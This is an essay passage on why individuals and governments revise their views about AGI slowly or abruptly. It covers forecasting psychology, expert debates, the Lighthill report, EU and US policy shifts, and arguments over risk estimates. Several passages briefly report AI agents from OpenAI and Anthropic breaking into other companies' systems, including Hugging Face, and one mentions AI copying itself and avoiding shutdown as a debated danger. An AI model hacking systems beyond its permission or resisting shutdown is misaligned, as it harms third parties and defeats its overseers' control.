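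A sceptic who was 90 per cent sure of her view and made the same error about AI would still be about 64 per cent sure after a result with a likelihood ratio of 9 against her view, when she should be 50 per cent sure. The experiment also found that people respond too little to the number of pieces of evidence, so ten separate successes would change her view less than they should. But the first error would also lead her to overreact to a chatbot's silly mistake, and an enthusiast to overreact to a slick demonstration. It therefore explains slow reactions to breakthroughs better than scepticism in general.

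Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in sports betting and in the market for share options, where people have money at stake. They didn't study beliefs about AI, so we are assuming that the pattern carries over.

### Explaining a failed forecast

People can keep a belief after a forecast based on it fails. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts in advance how likely an event was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known. Those who had been wrong generally changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required, and they defended themselves in a few standard ways. The table gives six of these defenses, with made-up examples of how each side of the AI debate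 could use them.

| Defence | A sceptic about AI | An enthusiast about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't right | "The model had seen the questions." | "Nobody gave it enough computing power." |
| Something unforeseen got in the way | "Who knew companies would spend so much?" | "A chip shortage slowed everyone down." |
| I was almost right | "It only just passed." | "It only just failed." |
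| I was wrong only about the timing | "Progress will stall next year." | "AGI will come next year." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Doubt protects people from hype." | "It is safer to prepare too early." |
| Unlikely things happen | "I did give it a 5 per cent chance." | "I never said it was certain." |

Any of these defences can be true. Herbert Simon's chess forecast, for example, really was wrong only about the timing. We should worry when someone uses them only after failures. A person who would have taken full credit for a narrow success can't fairly dismiss a narrow failure as a near miss. Tetlock's experts were forecasting things like the future of governments, so his results don't show how often people use these defences about AI.

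Research outside AI has also found that people have poor intuitions about exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that nearly tripled every year, and most of their estimates of its later values were far too low. Suppose an AI ability doubles every four months, so that after a year it is eight times its starting value. Someone who expects it to keep gaining seven times its starting value each year will predict that it reaches 22 times that value after three years, but it will actually reach 512 times.

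This matters only if the growth continues. Someone who expects it to slow down may have a good reason, and isn't making the mistake Wagenaar and Sagaria described.

### Judging by last year's model

In a modern version of Turing's second explanation, people generalise from older AI systems. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which language-processing researchers implied that the best systems were less capable than they really were.

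His first case was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They altered passages in a reading test in a way that fooled computer systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary passages and 39 on one set of altered ones. By 2019 a newer system scored 89 and 69. But researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described neural networks in general.

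Delays in research made this worse. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half looked only at BERT, a model from 2018. He didn't consider the delay unreasonable, because careful analysis takes time. But a reader who reviews the research will compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones, which may make the successes hard to believe. On a test of common sense that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96 per cent.

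Bowman also criticised how some researchers build tests. They ask people to write questions until a particular model gets them wrong, and then keep only those questions. Even if the model answers 99 questions in 100 correctly, it will score zero on the resulting test. Such a test can help developers find weaknesses, but the score doesn't measure how common they are.

His evidence concerns AI directly, but it shows what researchers wrote and cited, not what they or their readers believed. His samples were small, and he chose the cases to make his point. Still, the problem he describes gets worse as progress speeds up. By September 2026, for example, results from the summer of 2025 on FrontierMath's hardest problems no longer showed what the best models could do.

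### Mistakes a child wouldn't make

When a person can't count the letters in a short word, we rightly doubt that she can prove a theorem, and we may draw the same conclusion about a machine. In experiments published in 2024, the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people treat an AI's failure at a task that is easy for humans, or its success at one that is hard for humans, as highly informative about its general performance. Both inferences can be wrong, so people can end up trusting an AI too much or too little.

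People also see an unrepresentative sample of mistakes. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day and gets 99.9 per cent of them right, it still makes a thousand mistakes a day, and users share the funniest. A sceptic who sees one every morning could remember every example accurately and still greatly overestimate how often they occur. Someone who follows only the companies' announcements will underestimate it.

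Professional stakes could also matter. A translator has reason to hope that machines can't translate, and a scholar who has argued for decades that they can't think has a reputation to protect. Bowman describes a more public-spirited motive. Researchers who worry that companies will use biased systems may be tempted to stress the systems' limits to discourage their use. He thinks this backfires, because a company that can see its system working will stop listening to them, even when they are right about the harm. His warning is sensible, but he doesn't measure how many researchers do this, and a person's motive for a belief doesn't show whether the belief is wrong.

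### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps people keep their beliefs because they have never properly listened to the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and 11 who weren't. The worried were all experts, and nine of the unworried were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and debating the risk with each other.

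The median estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 20 per cent among worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among unworried ones. In terms of odds, the worried group's estimate was about 330 times the unworried group's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Even this narrowing overstates the effect of the debate, because many participants said they had moved for reasons other than its arguments.

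Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the unworried spent a median of 80 hours and the worried 31, and that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also had broadly similar expectations for the near future. They searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

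Both groups gave a probability of about 90 per cent to AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, not about whether machines can be intelligent. The unworried started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. The unworried also put less trust in long chains of theoretical argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the journal *Risk Analysis* (2025).

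So little change in belief may be normal among people who already know a subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in various fields who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

People who are new to a subject can change their views much more. At Harvard, an audience heard a talk about existential risk from AI and then a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The people who knew most about the topic beforehand changed their views least. This may be partly because they had already taken the arguments into account, and if so, they were right not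 to count them again. The audience members had chosen to attend, and their answers straight after the event don't show what they thought a month later.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mostly about history, and much less about the technology. Their explanation fits the Forecasting Research Institute's debate. The disputed questions are whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far back we should look when we predict technological change, and whether innovation speeds up, stays steady or slows down. Someone who looks at fifty years of computer chips may expect innovation to speed up, while someone who looks at the productivity of research, which economists have estimated halves about every 13 years, may expect it to slow down.

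Fisher and Severini based this conclusion on the arguments of well-known writers on each side, not on a survey. They go too far if they mean that technical results hardly matter, since such results have changed some forecasters' minds, including Robert de Neufville's. But people's views of history could explain why the same result changes one person's beliefs much more than another's.

### The same causes in enthusiasts

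Each of these causes can also keep an enthusiast's belief in place. Hope can make people believe that machines will think, and it is as strong a motive as the fear that can make others doubt it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s and has called this our "destiny".

Enthusiasts generalise from limited experience too. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in the early 1900s that coal production kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology and then to thought itself, and predicted in 1909 that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He wrongly assumed that a trend he had seen would continue for ever. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. The forecaster Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's best-known critic on this subject, believes that growth under competition follows an S-shaped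 curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

Enthusiasts can have a commercial stake in their beliefs, just as others have a professional one. A company raising money to build AGI benefits if investors think AGI is near, and its employees may own shares. These interests are a good reason to check such claims but a poor predictor of their accuracy, since company leaders were only a little too optimistic in Benjamin Todd's comparison of recent forecasts. Bowman also found exaggeration in research papers, including a prominent 2018 paper that claimed a system had equalled human translators.

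Enthusiasts may also underestimate how much of what they hear comes from other enthusiasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts when he wrote in 2014 that human-level machines would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of the people invited to take one of these surveys replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. People who attend a conference about AGI are presumably more likely than most to think it is coming.

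Belief in AGI can help bring it about. If several companies think that AGI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain an enormous advantage, each has a reason to spend as much as it can. Fisher and Severini think that AGI, if it comes, will owe a lot to this race. Doubt could likewise help prevent AGI, since nobody funds a project that everyone considers hopeless.

### What changed people's minds

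Some people have publicly changed their minds and explained why. Their reasons vary widely, though these people aren't a representative sample, and people don't always know what persuaded them.

Terry Winograd moved towards scepticism. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a program that could hold a typed conversation about toy blocks and move them in a simulated world. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which argued that computers could not understand language by such methods. His attempts to go beyond toy blocks contributed to this change, as did philosophy, especially Heidegger's view that people understand things mainly through using them. SHRDLU relied on hand-written rules, so his disappointment with it is weak evidence about systems that learn.

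Douglas Hofstadter did change his mind as machines improved. In 2022 he published some nonsensical questions, such as when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, which GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that he found this traumatic. Machines had improved much faster than he expected. In particular, he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network like a language model, in which signals travel through the layers in only one direction. (The model does read its own earlier words, which creates a kind of loop.) Hofstadter feared what was coming, but his fear didn't stop him from revising his beliefs.

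The writer Sarah Constantin kept her belief for reasons that, by her account, had more to do with people than with machines. In April 2023 she wrote that she wasn't worried about AI, mostly because she thought machine learning wasn't on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI* and now expects the industry to eventually create minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are".

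She had assumed that researchers who wanted to try unusual methods would get no funding and ruin their careers, and that nobody would pay to train robots. Then the robot company Figure AI raised $675 million, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, helped found a company to build AGI. She concluded that when success is worth enough, somebody will try even methods that seem too hard, expensive or strange. Large investments are strong evidence against her assumption that nobody would try, but only weak evidence that a method will work, since investors often lose their money.

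Constantin gave up her doubts about where the industry would end up, but remained sceptical about particular methods and existing systems. She still thinks a system has to interact with the physical world to master it, and that a model trained only on digital data won't invent molecular machines. She also thought the models of the time lacked real goals of their own.

François Chollet had said in advance what would impress him. In mid-2024 he argued that language models relied mostly on memory, citing their poor scores on his grid puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the puzzles that December, he called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote that it could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model had. He didn't call it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also didn't withdraw what he had said about earlier models, because he thought o3 worked differently, by searching through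 chains of reasoning while it solved each puzzle.

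## Why do governments revise their views late, or in jumps?

Sarah Constantin could announce her change of mind about AI in a post. A government mostly shows what it believes by passing laws, spending money and setting up offices, so when it does none of these things, people tend to assume that its leaders expect little from AI. That may be true, or the leaders may expect a great deal but see nothing useful to do about it, or think that the proposed measures would do more harm than good.

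A simple rule helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose a government can prepare now for AGI at a cost *C*, and the preparation will be worth *B* if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that it arrives, preparing is worthwhile when

$$p \times B > C$$

Officials who doubt that AGI is coming have a low *p*. Officials who expect it but have no workable plan have a low *B*. Officials who think that preparing would hold back their country's companies and let a rival get ahead have a high *C*. None of them will prepare, and an outside observer can't tell from their inaction which reason they have.

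The rule also shows how policy can jump even when beliefs change steadily. If preparing costs £1 billion and would be worth £4 billion, it becomes worthwhile when *p* passes 25 per cent. A minister whose estimate rises from 10 to 24 per cent over several years has no reason to act, but at 26 per cent she does.

### What policymakers believe

There is little good evidence about what policymakers, especially legislators, think of AGI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey, covered 111 American national security specialists between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. The respondents' median guess was that systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains would appear in 2032, and 80 per cent expected them by 2035.

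Most of these people don't dismiss AGI. But when they chose the biggest gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 59 per cent picked the speed of its response and 48 per cent picked its laws. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Many said their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is improving.

The survey has limits. The Institute for Security and Technology recruited people through its own networks, which probably favoured those who already took AI seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely, supported the work. The answers may also date quickly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author says that many respondents had revised their predictions in the previous few months. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers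 Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) adds that the survey closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The nearest thing to a survey of Congress's views on AGI is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author used one AI model to look up every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. Only about 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, but a politician who says nothing about AGI may still take it seriously. The author admits that the scoring was noisy, and a commenter who works in politics warned that members can voice concern about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

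About a third of the members who took AGI seriously were worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. So two politicians can agree that AGI is coming, yet one wants to slow down because AGI is dangerous while the other wants to speed up so that America gets it first.

Surveys of congressional staff are mostly about who should regulate AI, which is a different matter. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86 per cent of aides thought regulation should start with government, not private industry. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 per cent wanted a mixture of federal and state rules. But only 11 per cent of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. These were separate surveys, so we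 can't compare them exactly, but many people in Congress seem to want rules they don't expect to get.

There is even less evidence from Britain. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 per cent of MPs were optimistic about AI and 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for society. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament on the government's behalf that there was considerable debate about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

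Some British politicians want to go much further. According to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, the campaign group ControlAI said that month that more than 100 lawmakers supported its call for regulation, though its founder told The Epoch Times that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence. He has an interest in saying so, since his job is to inform them. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that he did so as a private member, and that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

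### The Lighthill report

Britain's best-known change of mind about AI was towards scepticism. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, was getting more and more applications for work on AI. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. The council deliberately chose an outsider because people in the field had a stake in the answer, but an outsider was also less able to tell a temporary obstacle from a permanent one.

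In his 1973 report, Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of research into general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect these two areas.

His main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers 30 possible moves at each turn has to examine 729 million sequences to look six moves ahead, and about 656 billion to look eight ahead. Programs that searched this way could solve toy problems but would be overwhelmed by real ones, unless people supplied a lot of knowledge about the problem. This was a good criticism of the programs of the time but a weaker forecast, because later programs searched far more selectively on far faster computers. It also had little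 bearing on systems that learn what to look for.

The council then cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. The government changed course in 1983. Japan had announced a national programme to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers, and Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million of public and industry money into advanced computing, including AI. Some commercial AI programs were selling by then, so the government had some evidence that the field was useful. But it was acting partly out of alarm at Japan's project, which later fell well short of its aims. Neither decision followed the technology closely, and the 1973 cut was too pessimistic about AI's long-run prospects.

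### The European Commission's one-year forecast

In a May 2025 speech about the European Union's budget, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the current budget was negotiated, people thought AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050. She said the Commission now expected this to happen in 2026. Later in 2025 a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, arguing that it was based on marketing by the heads of American AI companies and not on scientific evidence.

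Others had already complained that policymakers were too credulous. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This result counts less against von der Leyen's claim than it seems to, because the researchers were doubting one method, and a system can "approach human reasoning" without being AGI.

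Her forecast was too vague to score. During 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and matched people at unfamiliar games, so it looks better now than when she made it. But that doesn't mean she had good grounds for it. Someone who believes whatever salespeople say will sometimes be right, and will be just as confident when the salespeople are wrong.

She also used the forecast to support a modest claim, that the next seven-year budget should be flexible because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of it. That claim requires only that the future be uncertain. If the Commission had been confident that machines would reason like people within a year, we would expect it to have changed much more than its budgeting.

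### From GPT-5 to the "Super Intelligence Force"

White House officials drew the opposite conclusion three months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved.

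Sacks had a real argument against the scenario in which one company's AI improves itself and leaves its competitors far behind, because the leading companies' models were getting similar scores. Those scores are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since several companies can approach it together. In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, AI doesn't dramatically speed up its own development until 2027, so no model released in August 2025 could have disproved that part.

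A product launch is a poor measure of progress, partly because companies choose how often to release models. If AI ability doubles every eight months, a company that releases a model every two years will make each one eight times as capable as the last, while a company that releases one every two months will make each only 19 per cent more capable. AI is advancing equally fast in both cases, but the second company's launches will look like a slowdown.

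Launches can also make people revise their views upwards. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, far too big a change to be chance. ChatGPT was a fairly small technical advance on models OpenAI had already made available to developers, but it was the first that millions of people tried. The officials were probably responding more to what they could now see, and to the publicity, than to a sudden change in the technology. Hatz and colleagues expect further jumps.

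Officials who doubted that AGI was imminent still wanted to move quickly. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) This suggests that the Pentagon considered the technology important. In the rule above, its *C* was high because it thought caution carried large risks.

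On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several large technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says the companies would in effect police themselves.

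Much of the administration's apparent change of view since August 2025 was a change of wording. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order requiring government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The new name therefore covers spam filters as well as the most advanced models, and is no evidence that anyone in the government thinks machines have become more intelligent than people. Drew McDermott advised renaming a program "G0034" to see whether it still seems impressive, and the same test works here.

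In the accord, the companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* suggests several possible causes. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to pace the development of new models, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk. People across the country were objecting to the electricity demands of data centres, and elections were due in November.

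The promise about hacking suggests that the incidents mattered, since it deals with exactly what went wrong. Pressure from the companies probably mattered too, because they were offering to accept auditors without a law. There is less sign that the warnings persuaded Trump, who had repeatedly called them a "hoax" and blamed them on "negative forces". Clayton, in an interview quoted by Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to the Pentagon's position in January. All these possible causes came within about three months, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

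Most plausibly, the administration's view of AI changed less than its policy did. The incidents made some safeguards look more useful, and the companies' offer made them easier to adopt. That would be enough to change policy even if officials still disagreed about AGI. Clayton had also been in his post for only two months and had played no part in the claims about GPT-5. A government's view can appear to jump when different people speak for it, even if nobody has changed their mind.

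Clayton's group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Those recommendations will be better evidence of what the administration believes than the group's name.

### Why good forecasts don't reach policy

Policymakers could avoid some of these surprises by using forecasts, which are public and often detailed. In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, tries to explain why even people who take forecasts seriously make so little use of them. He writes mainly about the organisations that try to influence governments. He argues that many people forecast AI progress and many lobby for policies, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for the lobbying.

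His examples come from campaigns for AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Campaigners supported rules that applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The amount of computing power then became a less reliable guide to what a model could do, and he thinks this contributed to the veto of a Californian safety bill, SB 1047. The campaigners also did not prepare for AI to become a partisan issue, and Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI.

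Leicht thinks timing matters more in AI policy than in most other policy areas. The technology can make a proposal obsolete while people are still drafting it. Politicians have few fixed positions on AI, so a dramatic event can change their views quickly. Most of the time, though, the economic and military reasons to press ahead are too strong for campaigners to overcome. They have to wait for a brief opportunity, such as the first serious misuse of AI or obvious loss of jobs, and have a proposal ready when it comes. He therefore wants each organisation to bet on one forecast and build its alliances and reputation around it. For example, an organisation that expected AI to destroy jobs first would work closely with trade unions. If it guessed wrong, it might become irrelevant, but another organisation would have prepared for what did happen.

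This fits the accord of September 2026 quite well, because the hacking incidents created an opportunity and the companies had something to offer. It is less clear that better forecasts of AI would have prevented the failures Leicht lists. Some of them were failures to predict politics, and people can't predict who will win an election from knowing when a model will reach a certain ability. He also chose his examples after the event, when it was easier to see what campaigners should have expected.

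Governments also have trouble judging the evidence they receive. Many of the specialists surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said that the government lacks technical experts and can't test AI systems independently, so it relies on the companies that sell them. Suppose an official puts the chance that AGI is near at 10 per cent. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that companies will say it's near if it is, and an 80 per cent chance that they'll say so if it isn't, because they want investment either way. When they say it, her estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. If she then sees an event that she considers nine times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, her estimate should jump to more than 50 per cent.

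She followed Bayes' rule at each step, but her views still moved late and all at once because she had no trustworthy evidence in between. If her government had tested each new model itself, she could have changed her mind gradually. Britain set up its AI Security Institute partly to provide such evidence.

Conflicting advice makes the problem worse. If one expert tells an official that AGI is five years away and an equally qualified expert says fifty, she can find support for whatever she already wanted to do. She may also consider how people will judge her later. Her opponents can show exactly what she wasted if she spends money on a danger that never appears, but if she does nothing and the danger appears, she can say that the experts disagreed.

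### Should policy rest on forecasts at all?

Some critics think that policymakers are right to ignore certain forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works here:

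1. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Nothing that has happened before is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
2. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the people who govern it will behave.
3. Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.
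4. A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it reveals almost nothing about how well someone estimates very small risks.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another also knows it, but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so she says 1 per cent even when the truth is one in a million. By a standard scoring method, the two would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 per cent sure that the better one would have the better score. (We could catch the second forecaster sooner by checking only the events to which she gave 1 per cent, but we would still need roughly a thousand of them.)

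Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of open AI models, on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They do think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful if the outcome is well defined, though they consider exam scores a bad guide to what AI will do in the real world.

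Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to doubt the numbers. But a reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader suggested choosing policies that would also be worthwhile if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in a note that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't show which policy would turn out better.

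A government that waits for certainty about AGI is still betting on how likely it is. Suppose the £1 billion preparation described earlier takes four years, so it is useless if started only after AGI has arrived. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent, waiting is the better choice, because it saves £1 billion and gives up an expected benefit of £0.4 billion. If the chance is 40 per cent, waiting saves the same £1 billion but gives up £1.6 billion. A minister who waits because she refuses to estimate the chance is acting as if it were below 25 per cent. If the preparation took only a month, she could sensibly wait for much better evidence.

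Lazar and Pascal's *AGI and Democracy* gives a political version of this reply. Companies are already trying to build AGI, and even some prominent sceptics don't rule it out within the decade. If the public waits until everyone agrees that AGI is close, it may lose the chance to decide whether anyone should build it. This is a good reason to start the debate early, but it doesn't show which restrictions, if any, the public should choose.

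The two sides can agree on some measures. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought experts together with two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Most participants thought the risks would grow as systems became more capable and autonomous, rather than depend on a single moment when AGI arrived. A government that takes this view can train its own experts, test new models and require companies to report serious incidents. Agents have already broken into other companies' systems, so these measures would be useful even if AGI never came. But governments can't avoid the disputed forecasts when they consider a measure as costly as halting the development of more capable models, because whether it is worth the cost depends on how likely the danger is.
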